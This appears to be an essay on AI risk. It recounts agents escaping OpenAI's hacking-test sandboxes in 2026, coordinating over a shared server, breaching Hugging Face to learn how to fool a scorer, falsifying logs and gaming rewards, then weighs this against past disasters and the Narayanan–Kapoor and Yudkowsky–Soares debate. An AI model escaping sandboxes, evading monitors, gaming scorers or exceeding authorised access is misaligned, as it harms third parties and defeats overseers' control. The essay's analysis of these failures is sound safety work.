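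OpenAI later released GPT-6.2 Astra, which performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work. thezvi also quotes OpenAI's finding that the newer model showed more signs of recognizing that it was being tested, so its similar scores are somewhat weaker evidence of alignment than GPT-6 Astra's.

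## AI agents outside their test environments in 2026

In July 2026, a large group of OpenAI's agents escaped a test of their hacking ability, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, but OpenAI did not find evidence that its agents were responsible until 20 July.

### What OpenAI believed about its agents

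OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which a model has to turn a specified weakness in a program into a working attack. The company had switched off the filters that stop its public models from doing such work, to measure the most the models could do. This left the isolation of the test environment as the main protection.

According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, each agent worked in a sandbox, a closed-off computing environment with no direct internet connection. The agents needed software packages, so OpenAI let them use an internal server that fetched packages, which the company saw as a way to limit contact with the outside world. But all the agents shared the server, so they could leave one another messages there, and previously unknown flaws in its software gave them a route to the internet.

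Two METR staff members and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, later spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents had done. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model. OpenAI had trained this model to be persistent and to work with other agents, and never meant to release it. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

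### Two months of warnings

Agents had been looking for ways out since the spring. On 8 May, during training, one received a spreadsheet task that depended on online files it could not open. It tried to reach the internet through the package server and failed. Four days later, another agent left a note on the server asking other agents to upload a missing file if they had it. By 26 May, agents had reached the internet. Around the same time, a team at OpenAI noticed the forbidden internet access and an agent's use of the message board.

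On 26 June agents in an ExploitGym run took administrator control of the server. A monitoring tool raised an alarm the next day. Responders traced the alarm to ExploitGym and saw that the agents were using the server as a message board and as a way into the wider network. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. They may have expected a hacking test to set off such alarms.

The agents kept going until their traffic brought the server down on 4 July. Responders then discovered the takeover, replaced the server and blocked the flaw that had made it possible. OpenAI restarted its hacking tests on 7 July, and agents were on the internet again soon after midnight, Universal Time.

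Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as warnings that the company missed or failed to act on. OpenAI accepts in hindsight that some of them could have prompted an earlier response. It also reports that in early July the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board or how much the agents' communication mattered. If so, whoever approved the restart was probably walking blind. Correct information would probably have changed that decision, because OpenAI stopped the tests two weeks later, once it understood the problem.

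The advice of 27 June is harder to excuse, because responders had already linked the message board and the movement through the network to one test. They misjudged what this activity could lead to.

### Hugging Face noticed first

Hugging Face cut the agents off on 13 July. When the company disclosed the attack three days later, it had already told law enforcement but did not know who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data.

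Two days later a monitoring tool at OpenAI raised an alarm that agents had broken into more of the company's own research systems. Nothing yet connected this with Hugging Face. On 20 July responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with an outside service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had replaced two of those credentials during its own response. Its investigators had also found the name of OpenAI's server and the same outside account. The next day OpenAI publicly admitted that one of its models had caused the breach, as reported in Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

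OpenAI found the link because its agents went on to attack OpenAI itself. Hugging Face would probably have traced the attack eventually, since it already had the server's name. But by then most of the damage was over. At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including important coordinators of the attack, had stopped at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues could not explain why. The investigators suspect that some outside process ended the runs.

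The table lists five episodes in which OpenAI's agents went beyond their test or training environments. "By" before a date means that a public account existed no later than that date. OpenAI described some of the earlier events at the Black Hat security conference before publishing its report on 26 August.

| What the agents did | When | When OpenAI noticed | Public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
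| Reached the internet during training | 26 May | About the same time, by one internal team | By 26 August |
| Took control of the package server | 26 June | Alarm on 27 June, takeover found on 5 July | By 26 August |
| Broke into Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 16 July by Hugging Face, 21 July by OpenAI |
| Broke into more of OpenAI's research systems | 19 July | 19 July | By 26 August |
| Reached the internet during training | 20 September | Within 15 minutes | By 26 September |

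OpenAI often noticed something quickly, but in May and June it took much longer to understand what it had noticed, and longer still to tell anyone outside the company. OpenAI calculates that the monitoring it has since installed would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is believable, but an earlier alert would have helped only if someone had then stopped the run, and nobody stopped it on 27 June.

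Companies other than OpenAI had such problems too. The Decoder reported in *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* that METR had recorded 44 cases in which leading companies' agents went against what their users wanted, escaped from a test or made up results. The count covers much more than escapes, so it does not measure how often agents escape.

### What the agents were after

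Many ExploitGym tasks, roughly 30% to 40% by its creators' estimate, were impossible because the specified weakness could not produce a working attack. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks (22%) had never been solved by any model, and that these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. An agent with an impossible task could succeed only by cheating, and some agents had budgets large enough to keep trying for days.

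In July, the usual explanation was that the agents were trying to get the answers. Fortune (2026) reported that they had been searching Hugging Face's datasets for solutions and might not have classed this as cheating. OpenAI's August report still describes them as trying to find solutions online.

Wijk and colleagues reached a somewhat different conclusion: the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how an automatic scorer worked, so that they could fool it. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to generate the code that proved success on any task. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and inferred that a scorer would also check how they had obtained the code. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the agents could have received full marks by submitting the codes they already had.

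The two explanations overlap. Among 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, an automatic analysis found that 97 were interested in the scorer and 89 in solutions or records of other attempts. It classed the scorer as the main motive for about 60% of the agents and solutions or records for about 30%. The investigators had no time to check these labels carefully. The difference still matters because a developer could hide the answers to a test fairly easily, but if agents want to know how they will be judged, they will target any system that might hold a clue.

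The investigators also found that agents often knew they were exceeding their task. One wrote in its reasoning, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra". A few held back. One refused to take part, and another kept using stolen credentials but decided not to restart or delete Hugging Face's machines. Yet of 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90% joined it.

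Some agents risked failing their own tasks to get information for other agents. A developer who assumed that each agent would pursue only its own score would not have expected this.

### Gaps in the investigation

OpenAI limited the outside investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July. This excluded the warnings in May and the later attack on OpenAI's own systems. The investigators also agreed not to assess the company's safeguards or its response. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. The investigators state that, except where the report notes otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. They took no payment, but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which they valued at about $400,000.

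The investigators could not run the research model behind most of the attack because OpenAI had restricted access to it. They had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read them. Sol had taken part in the attack and tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about. The investigators could not rule out that it had misled them.

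About 7% of the transcripts contained entries that agents had falsified while experimenting with ways to deceive the scorer. All the falsifications that the investigators found were small and obvious, but subtler ones would have been harder to find. The broad account is still well supported because the message board, the transcripts and Hugging Face's own findings agree, though the percentages for motives are less reliable.

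### How far misconfiguration explains it

OpenAI did not know that its package server offered a way out of the test set-up, and it had not removed the impossible tasks. It also did not know what the model had learned until it looked back through millions of training and test runs.

In one training task, an agent had to save a social media post with a particular time on it, but had no tool for setting the time. It took full control of the machine, changed the time and received a reward. OpenAI found that this kind of probing, cheating and the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication between agents had all increased during training. The company already had monitors that read a model's reasoning, but had used them mainly on its staff's coding work. As with sycophancy the year before, it could have looked for the fault but had not.

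A better sandbox would have protected Hugging Face without changing what the model tended to do, and OpenAI might have learned about that tendency later, in a less protected setting. The agents' setup also affected their behavior. After the incident, OpenAI gave models the instructions and software from its commercial products, and their tendency to compromise infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold in preliminary tests.

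That is a large improvement, but even a rare tendency is dangerous when many agents run at once. Suppose each agent, working alone, has a 1 in 10,000 chance of escaping. A developer who tests 1,000 agents has about a 90% chance of seeing no escapes. If the developer then runs 20,000, the chance that at least one escapes is 1 − 0.9999^20,000, or about 86%. OpenAI's July tests involved tens of thousands of agents. If the agents share a message board, one that escapes can tell all the others how.

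"Misconfiguration" poorly describes the July incident, because the agents got out mainly through previously unknown flaws in another company's software. It better fits the escape in September, when a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI fixed the flaw behind the server takeover on 5 and 6 July, but agents found another within days. The September escape came after two months of security work. Each time, OpenAI could correctly name a specific fault, but that did not help it predict the next one.

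OpenAI attributed the July incident to "a rare and unexpected confluence of events" involving impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents. That exact combination may have been rare, but OpenAI's own timeline shows that agents with impossible tasks were leaving messages and looking for a way out as early as May. The company now designs its research systems assuming that any single protection may fail, as aircraft makers after the Comet crashes designed structures to survive a broken part.

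### Pauses and restarts

On 20 July OpenAI blocked ExploitGym from running. It also paused frontier models on its research computers wherever they could run code or use tools that might reach the internet, then reviewed each kind of work before letting it resume. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the research model and its derivatives.

In August OpenAI announced a wider pause, described in Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). It had stopped reinforcement learning (training by reward) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It cited the July attack and early evidence that its upcoming Astra model might be dangerously good at hacking. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold while it used smaller runs to test the model's behaviour and the new safeguards.

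The company also now aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of a worrying sign. If they cannot establish within another 30 minutes that a serious alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity. This reverses the burden of proof from June, when the run continued because nobody had shown that it was dangerous, an approach that resembles Kehoe's rule for leaded petrol. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers.

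The September escape tested these changes. Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026) reports that monitoring flagged the breach in 15 minutes, but the automatic shutdown failed and the model ran for another two and a half hours. Detection was much better than in July, but stopping a run was still unreliable.

OpenAI paused training of its most capable models again, this time for 11 days. It had teams of agents try to escape from the strengthened environments, and they succeeded. The agents used previously unknown software flaws and badly configured services to get out of sandboxes and reach the live internet, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI made repairs, improved its monitoring and shutdown systems, and resumed training on 1 October. It explained its reasons publicly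 on 23 October in *Securing our frontier model training environment*.

The company's main reason for restarting was that its tests had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. Routes that are difficult to use, or that a monitor would detect, could still exist. For the detectable routes, safety depends on the monitor working and on a person or an automatic system ending the run in time.

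An independent review found weaknesses in the monitors. METR and Redwood Research carried out the pilot review earlier in the year and published it on 22 October. They found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of actions from being monitored, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI told the reviewers it had patched all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

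### Limited harm and late discovery

Some facts about 2026 are fairly reassuring. The July agents copied four private code repositories and some internal data from Hugging Face, but OpenAI found no effect on its own customers' data. Hugging Face's chief executive said he strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent. OpenAI published a detailed account of its failures and let outsiders read the agents' private reasoning. By September it was detecting an escape in minutes.

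It is less reassuring that another company detected the most serious attack and announced it before OpenAI knew that its agents were involved. OpenAI reviewed its agents' past activity only after the July attack, and has since told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity linked to those agents. Much of this activity may have been minor, and a notice does not necessarily mean that there was a break-in.

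The evidence from July favours the less reassuring view. The harm was limited partly because the agents were trying to get better test scores and were little inclined to cause damage, and partly because so many of them stopped at once on 12 July. OpenAI had planned neither of these as a safeguard. September was better, but a two-and-a-half-hour delay could matter a great deal with a more capable model.

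One of the outside investigators, writing personally on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the July attack "a major warning shot" that "might be the last one we get". That may be too pessimistic, since another escape followed within ten weeks. But investigators could reconstruct the July attack because the agents wrote openly about it on the message board and in their reasoning. Astra's written reasoning shows less, so a similar attack by its successors could be much harder to explain.

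## How far the historical cases apply to AI

OpenAI took about eight weeks to understand what its agents were doing on the internet, but the dangers of leaded petrol took decades to become known. If AI resembles the older technologies, its developers will probably make serious mistakes and then correct them after some harm. But AI may differ from those technologies in ways that make mistakes harder to notice or impossible to correct.

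### The seven cases side by side

In the table, time to correction runs from first use, or the first experiment, until the people in charge had good evidence of the truth. The entry for the bomb calculations is based on Castle Bravo because the physicists before Trinity got the right answer.

| Case | Type of ignorance | Source of the belief | What corrected it | Time to correction | Could anyone reverse the harm? |
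|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Castle Bravo | Confident error | A calculation that left out a reaction | The explosion | Immediate | No |
| Comet | Confident error | A fatigue test on an overloaded specimen | Wreckage and a new test | About two years | No |
| Leaded petrol | No information, then confident error | Research paid for by the seller | Independent measurements and studies of children | More than 40 years | No |
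| Recombinant DNA | No information | Reasoning without data | Animal experiments and uneventful use | About six years | No serious harm appeared |
| GPT-4o update | Confident error | Users' approval and tests of other faults | Early usage and feedback | Three days | The update, but not its effects on users |
| Tests that models recognise | Developers know that scores may mislead, but not by how much | Good test scores | Partial checks, such as looking inside the model | Still open | Depends on what the tests missed |
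| OpenAI's agents in 2026 | Confident error, despite warnings | Trust in a sandbox | A further attack and stolen credentials | About eight weeks | Partly |

In most of these cases, people learned of the danger because something went wrong while the technology was in use. The biologists are the main exception, and they were lucky that there was little danger to find.

How long a harm took to correct had little to do with how bad it was. Leaded petrol probably hurt more people than all the other cases together, and it took the longest to correct. The time depended more on how soon the harm appeared and how easily people could trace it to its cause. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, and his co-author Sayash Kapoor drew a similar contrast in an April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. When a vehicle fails, people can usually tell that the product was at fault,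 and the maker's reputation suffers at once. Harm from a social media feed is much harder to show, and researchers still disagree about it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect some uses of AI to resemble transport and others to resemble social media. If they are right, quick corrections like the one to GPT-4o are a poor guide to how soon people will correct harms that build up slowly.

### What a few remembered disasters can show

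People are more likely to remember disasters than uneventful launches. Suppose engineers launch 1,000 new technologies, and 10 end in disaster because the engineers missed a serious hazard. If historians write about nine of the disasters but only one in a hundred of the uneventful launches, the record will contain nine disasters and about 10 uneventful launches. Nearly half the recorded launches will be disasters, although the true rate was 1%.

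Some of the builders whose launches have been forgotten probably knew as little as de Havilland did and were lucky. Without counting them, nobody can say how dangerous walking blind is.

Accidents are hard to count fully, even in a small industry. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada warns in *Marine transportation safety investigation report M23A0169* that its list of submersible accidents may be incomplete because operators do not always report them. The AI cases have a different bias, because much of what outsiders know about them comes from OpenAI, which published detailed accounts of its failures. Companies that published nothing could have had worse failures.

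Medicine comes closer to a full count of missed hazards. In 2017, Nicholas Downing and colleagues reported in *JAMA* on all 222 new drugs that American regulators approved between 2001 and 2010. Of these, 71 (32%) later came off the market for safety reasons, received a prominent warning, or were the subject of a safety communication from regulators. Only three (about 1.4%) were withdrawn. So even with a complete list of approvals, the rate of missed hazards could be about one in three or one in 74, depending on how serious a hazard has to be to count.

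Neither figure applies to AI. The drugs had been through clinical trials, and regulators collected reports of side effects for years afterwards, but comparable records barely exist for most AI risks. The seven cases show how capable, well-funded people badly misjudged dangers, but not how often AI developers will do the same.

### Slow spread as a safeguard

Narayanan and Kapoor think people will usually have time to correct mistakes with AI. They call it a "normal technology", meaning that, like electricity or the internet, it can transform society while people remain in control of it. They distinguish between inventing AI methods, developing products and deciding to use them. Methods may improve quickly, but organisations are slow to change how they work. Factory owners gained little from electricity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, because they had to redesign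 their factories around it. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. AI use has grown since, but in a 2026 interview with Mounk, *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan still expected the main effects to take "decades, not months or years".

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread most slowly where mistakes are dangerous. One of their examples is a tool from the company Epic that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. Its inputs included whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it could "predict" cases that a doctor had already spotted. They see this as a reason why hospitals and other cautious users adopt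 complex models slowly. But the tests also gave false reassurance, and slow adoption did not keep the tool out of hospitals.

They also argue that an AI system has to earn trust in minor jobs before anyone gives it important ones. They imagine a robot whose owner tells it to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. If the robot took the order literally, it might ignore traffic laws or steal the paperclips, and its owner would shut it down. No one would then put it in charge of anything important.

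The essay presents a worldview and describes what its authors consider the median outcome. It gives no probabilities and leaves out military AI. Its authors also say that rapid adoption of AI in high-stakes work would make regulation harder, so people should watch for it.

Catastrophic misalignment has been called a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that further research could settle the matter. For example, in early 2025 astronomers gave the asteroid 2024 YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, then resolved the question with more measurements. By this definition, atmospheric ignition was a speculative risk in 1942, and physicists still had good reason to investigate it before they exploded a bomb. Calling a risk speculative therefore doesn't justify going ahead without an answer.

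Slow adoption also offers little protection against a system that can do harm before anyone adopts it. Narayanan and Kapoor accept a version of this point about criminals and other attackers in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (AI as Normal Technology, May 2026), which replies to the writer Derek Thompson's argument that AI is unusual because even its developers do not know its risks. They note that an attacker does not have to wait for organisations to adopt AI, so they rely on stronger defences across society instead. An escaped agent doesn't have to wait either. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on a model that OpenAI never meant to release, whereas the 2025 essay had treated risk as coming mainly from the use of AI rather than its development.

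Narayanan and Kapoor discussed the attack in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents* (AI as Normal Technology, September 2026). They agree with security specialists that OpenAI took too few precautions and that known methods would have prevented the break-in. But they write that controlling AI agents is still an unsolved problem, and that people will keep control of more capable agents only if they invest enough in new methods. This position is more cautious than a general trust in slow adoption. They remain "cautiously optimistic", provided that investment happens.

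### Warning signs and the *Titan* submersible

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares doubt that early failures will help much because, they argue, a warning is useless to people who cannot interpret it or do not know how to respond. Their main example in *Won't there be early warnings researchers can use to identify problems?*, from *If Anyone Builds It*, is *Titan*, a submersible that the American company OceanGate used to take paying passengers to the wreck of the *Titanic*, about 3,800 metres down. It imploded on 18 June 2023, killing all five aboard.

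The middle of *Titan*'s hull was a carbon-fibre cylinder, whereas deep-diving submersibles usually have a steel or titanium sphere. According to the Transportation Safety Board of Canada, engineers would normally put full-scale hulls of a new kind through hundreds or even thousands of pressure cycles. OceanGate tested the finished hull four times, while de Havilland had put its Comet cabin section through about 18,000 cycles. Instead of testing more, OceanGate relied on strain gauges to measure how much the hull deformed and acoustic sensors to detect the sound of breaking fibres.

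On 15 July 2022, as *Titan* returned from its 80th dive, people aboard and on a nearby boat heard a loud bang. *Hull Failure and Implosion of Submersible Titan* (NTSB, 2025) later concluded that layers of the hull had probably separated. An intact hull deforms in proportion to the water pressure, so a graph of strain against depth is a straight line. After the bang, the line from some gauges curved near the surface and became straight again deeper down. Separated layers would produce this pattern because they move independently until the water presses them together.

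OceanGate missed the change because it plotted strain against time, which made it hard to compare one dive with another. The NTSB plotted strain against depth, which it describes as similar to a standard method for testing materials, and the change was visible. The acoustic alarm failed because OceanGate had based its expectations on earlier hulls made by another process, and the damaged hull never produced the sounds that would have set off an alert. *Titan* then reached the depth of the wreck twice more without trouble, which gave OceanGate further reassurance.

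The official reports blame slightly different failures. The NTSB says that OceanGate's flawed analysis left it unaware of the damage. *Coast Guard Marine Board of Investigation releases report on Titan submersible* (U.S. Coast Guard, 2025) emphasises that OceanGate took no action on data that "should have been analyzed and acted on". The Canadian report of 2026 supports both criticisms, finding that OceanGate analysed the strain data inconsistently and had no set response to an anomaly.

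According to the NTSB, OceanGate was walking blind when *Titan* made its last dive, in that it did not know about the damage. But its director of marine operations, David Lochridge, had warned managers about the general danger in January 2018. Lochridge, whom OceanGate then fired, told them that repeated dives could damage the hull and that monitoring was not enough when a hull could fail in milliseconds.

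Yudkowsky and Soares say that OceanGate could not heed the readings because nobody had a mature theory of carbon-fibre hulls. The official findings support this only in part. The company could not have worked out how many dives the hull had left, because it had never tested a full-size hull to destruction, and in its other tests the time between the first curved line and failure had varied. But an ordinary graph of the readings would have shown that the hull had changed, and an unexplained change in a hull that carries people is reason enough to stop diving.

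People can therefore act on a warning they do not fully understand, provided they decide in advance to stop if they see an unexplained change. OpenAI's new rule for pausing its agents after an unresolved alarm works this way. Such a rule will often stop work unnecessarily, because the field produces many strange results and most are harmless. Yudkowsky and Soares are right that an optimist can always find an excuse for the latest strange result. Fortune (2026) reported that some people called the Hugging Face break-in a marketing stunt.

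### AI can respond to being tested

Testing an AI model differs from measuring petrol exhaust because the model may behave differently when it recognises a test. Yudkowsky and Soares expect this problem to get worse as models improve and mistake fewer tests for real situations. They also point out that when a model tries to harm its operators in a laboratory exercise, researchers often cannot tell whether it is planning or acting out a familiar story about AI. Developers who dismiss such results may be right most of the time, but Yudkowsky and Soares think that one mistake could be fatal.

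Narayanan and Kapoor reply that deception is an engineering problem in which the defenders have several advantages. Developers can examine a model's internal workings, which no poker player can do to an opponent, and they can use other AI systems to look for deception. They can also limit what a model has access to, so that a deceptive model can do less damage. Some earlier products also behaved differently when tested. Researchers caught Volkswagen's cars doing this by measuring their emissions on the road.

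The reply works better for a car than for an AI model. Volkswagen's software followed fixed rules, so it could not get better at spotting tests as investigators improved them. New AI models often do get better at spotting tests. Limits on a model's access help whatever the model is like, but someone has to check that they work, and OpenAI's agents found ways out of several sandboxes in 2026. Anthropic's work on the internals of Claude Sonnet 4.5 shows that developers can recover some of the information that test awareness hides, so the difference between the car and the model is one of degree for now. It would become much more serious if models got better at hiding their reasoning faster than researchers got better at reading it.

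### AI developers have less theory to rely on

The physicists who studied atmospheric ignition could calculate a worst case, and the engineers at Farnborough could explain how a crack had spread. AI developers have nothing as reliable for predicting how a more capable model will behave. Yudkowsky and Soares compare them to alchemists in the year 1100, for whom half a dozen plans for turning lead into gold were no better than one, because nobody understood what lead and gold were. They add that experts could study *Titan*'s wreckage and establish why it failed, but that after an AI disaster there might be nobody who knew what the AI had been thinking.

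But people have often made dangerous machines work before they had a sound theory. The Wright brothers designed their early gliders from published tables of air pressure, and their 1901 glider produced only about a third of the lift they had calculated. They then built a small wind tunnel and measured the lift of up to 200 model wings. They also concluded that a standard figure in the lift equation was about 50% too high. In 1902 they built a new glider from their own measurements and made hundreds of flights in it. They added an engine only after those flights, and first flew with it in December 1903.

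This method suited their problem. They glided low over sand, so most failures caused only bruises and a damaged glider, and they could use what they learned from each flight on the next. A small wing in a tunnel also behaved enough like a large one to be a useful guide. And the brothers were their own test pilots, so they had every reason to find out whether the machine was safe. Once they carried passengers, they were no longer the only ones at risk. In September 1908 a propeller broke during a demonstration for the US Army, and the crash injured Orville and killed his passenger, Thomas Selfridge.

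AI developers can copy some of these methods, such as testing small models before large ones and releasing a new system to a few users first. But a small model is a less reliable guide to a large one than a scale-model wing is to a full-size wing, because developers often cannot predict which abilities a larger model will acquire. Much of the risk also falls on others, such as Hugging Face, which had no say in how OpenAI ran its hacking tests.

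Having a theory does not guarantee safety, either. OceanGate calculated that its hull had a comfortable safety margin at the depth of the *Titanic*, but the NTSB explains that the calculations assumed perfectly shaped carbon fibre. The real hull had wrinkles, pores and gaps in the glue. Castle Bravo's designers understood fusion well but left out an important reaction. The lack of theory in AI is a serious disadvantage, mainly because it leaves developers dependent on trial and error, and whether that is acceptable depends on how bad the errors are.

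### The first serious failure might be the last

Early submarines often flooded, crashed or exploded, and engineers learned from these failures to build better ones. Yudkowsky and Soares think people cannot learn to build superintelligent AI (AI far more capable than humans) this way, because the first serious failure could kill everyone. They suggest that humanity might learn to read the warning signs if it could destroy the world and try again a few dozen times.

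This kind of danger is not unique to AI. The physicists before Trinity also faced it, but they had a theory they could use to calculate the risk. Nobody knows how to do a comparable calculation for a superintelligent system, so the lack of theory matters much more for AI than it did for the Wright brothers.

Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that such a failure is unlikely to come first, because a system's flaws appear in minor jobs and its owners then repair it or stop using it. The events of 2026 fit this view fairly well. The Hugging Face break-in did limited damage, and OpenAI detected the September escape much sooner.

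Narayanan and Kapoor's strongest argument is that developers can learn from small failures, but it assumes that small failures have the same causes as large ones. A system that behaved well until it was powerful enough to misbehave successfully would do every minor job well. Narayanan and Kapoor discuss this possibility, known as deceptive alignment, and again answer that developers can detect deception. Their argument therefore depends on tests that a deceptive model cannot pass.

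Learning from failure also depends on having enough time between small failures and large ones. Aircraft designers had years to learn from the Comet crashes before a new generation of jets went into service. An AI company can start using a new model for its own research without waiting for customers to accept it. OpenAI restarted its hacking tests only two days after discovering the server takeover in July.

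More years without a disaster would not settle the argument, because Yudkowsky and Soares also expect early systems to do limited harm. Researchers could learn more by training hidden faults into models and asking investigators who do not know the faults to find them. If the investigators kept succeeding as models became more capable, Narayanan and Kapoor's confidence in detection would be better justified. Repeated failures would suggest that a good safety record is weak evidence of what a model would do with more power.

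## What makes this ignorance more or less likely

Investigators can search for a model's hidden faults only if they have access to it, tests suited to its abilities, and enough time before anyone deploys it. Rapid progress, secrecy and competition can take these away. Companies also need a reason to look for faults, and someone has to act on what they find.

### Abilities that outgrow the tests

Most of what a developer knows about safety comes from models it has already tested. This evidence is fairly reliable for a slightly better model, but less so for a much better one, because the old tests may be too easy and nobody may have thought to test for the new abilities. For example, GPT-6.2 Astra got a perfect score on the UK AI Security Institute's simulated network, so the test could not measure how much more the model could have done.

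*Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* argues that unexpected leaps will become more likely as AI makes experiments faster and cheaper, because researchers will move from known designs to new ones. This is a plausible prediction, not a finding. The shift would matter for safety because developers have years of experience with how familiar designs fail, but none with new ones.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) illustrates how acceleration could shorten the time for testing. Gan, an economist, models the period between the first AI that automates machine-learning engineering and the first that surpasses human scientists in every field. He assumes that AI systems at the end of this period make research ten times as fast as at the start, for the same computing power. At full speed the period lasts 18 months, with the first half taking about 15 months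 and the second about 3. A team that needed three months for a thorough safety study could complete five in the first half and one in the second. The figures are illustrative, and Gan takes the 18 months from a worked example by the forecasting group AI Futures Project.

His model separates the danger of using a capable AI system from the danger of training a stronger one "whose properties nobody yet knows". Safety knowledge reduces both. A year of safety research at the model's normal rate cuts the danger at every later level of ability by nearly two thirds. A delay that produced no such knowledge would only lengthen people's exposure to the systems already in use. A pause in AI development, like the biologists' pause in 1974, is therefore most useful if researchers use it to learn about the risks.

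### Models that only the company uses

Many safety checks happen shortly before a model's public release, when its developer may already have been using it for months. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) explains why companies use their best models internally first. AI researchers are an AI company's scarcest and most valuable staff. A model that can do some of their work helps the company build the next model sooner, so the company furthest ahead gains the most. Google was already generating more than a quarter of its new code with AI in 2024.

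Stix and colleagues also expect companies to cut back on public releases to keep their advantage. Outsiders would then learn about the most capable models late or never. In April 2025 they wrote that governance of internal use "appears absent", though they acknowledged that outsiders knew little about it. Some outside review of internal systems has begun since then.

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face supports their concern. Most of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI kept for internal use, so a rule requiring tests only before release would not have applied to it.

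In their worst case, a company unknowingly gives safety research, or the training of its next model, to an AI system that is secretly pursuing its own goals. Some of the company's information about the next model would then come from a system with a motive to distort it. A mild version of this problem arose when investigators of the Hugging Face attack relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, to read the transcripts.

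A company can legitimately keep some details from the public, such as those that would help criminals, and still show them to a few trusted outsiders. Stix and colleagues recommend this kind of targeted disclosure, in which the company gives selected government agencies and staff a safety report before it starts using a model internally.

### Does liability reward not looking?

If a company tests for a serious fault and finds it, the written results may later help someone sue. A cautious lawyer might therefore prefer that engineers not run the test, or at least not write down what they find.

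The incentive is real but easy to overstate. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) explains that American courts judge negligence by what is reasonable, even if most of an industry does less. In 1932 a court found a tugboat's owner at fault for not carrying a working radio receiver, although going without one was common. A receiver cost little compared with the cargo lost without one. By the same reasoning, a developer could be liable for skipping an inexpensive test that would have revealed a grave danger.

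Kierans and colleagues argue that good records reduce a company's legal exposure. They cite research in which judges, lawyers and insurers confirmed this for the nuclear industry. Courts have much less experience with AI, so developers cannot be sure of the same treatment. Good records also do not guarantee that anyone is looking for problems. Before the 2011 Fukushima disaster, Japan's nuclear industry followed formal safety procedures while practising what two researchers called "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge.

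Liability is also weakest for the worst dangers, because no company can pay more than it has. Since 1957, American law has capped the nuclear industry's liability at the most insurance it can obtain, even though an accident could cost far more. An AI developer that would go bankrupt after a moderate disaster has no further financial reason to learn whether a much larger one is possible.

### The race to build AI first

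Testing takes time that a company in a race may feel it can't spare. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of this pressure. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI succeeds with a probability equal to the team's safety level and otherwise causes a disaster.

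Suppose two teams have capabilities of 0.8 and 0.5, both know this, and each thinks losing the race is as bad as a disaster. If the leader chooses safety of 0.3, it scores 0.5 (0.8 minus 0.3). The rival could match that score only by giving up all precautions. Winning would then mean certain disaster, so the rival has nothing to gain. If the leader chose safety of 0.4, it would score 0.4, and the rival could win with safety just under 0.1. The rival would prefer a nearly 10% chance of success to certain defeat. The most safety the leader can choose without risking defeat is therefore 0.3, which leaves a 70% chance of disaster.

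In general, the leader's safety equals its lead divided by the teams' enmity, up to a maximum of 1. Enmity runs from 0, when a team does not mind who succeeds, to 1, when it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. If enmity in the example fell to 0.5, the leader could double its safety from 0.3 to 0.6. If enmity stayed at 1 but the lead shrank to 0.1, safety would fall to 0.1.

Armstrong and colleagues also asked how the danger depends on what the teams know. The table shows the results of their formulas for two teams whose capabilities are equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and a maximum. A higher maximum means that skill matters more relative to cutting corners.

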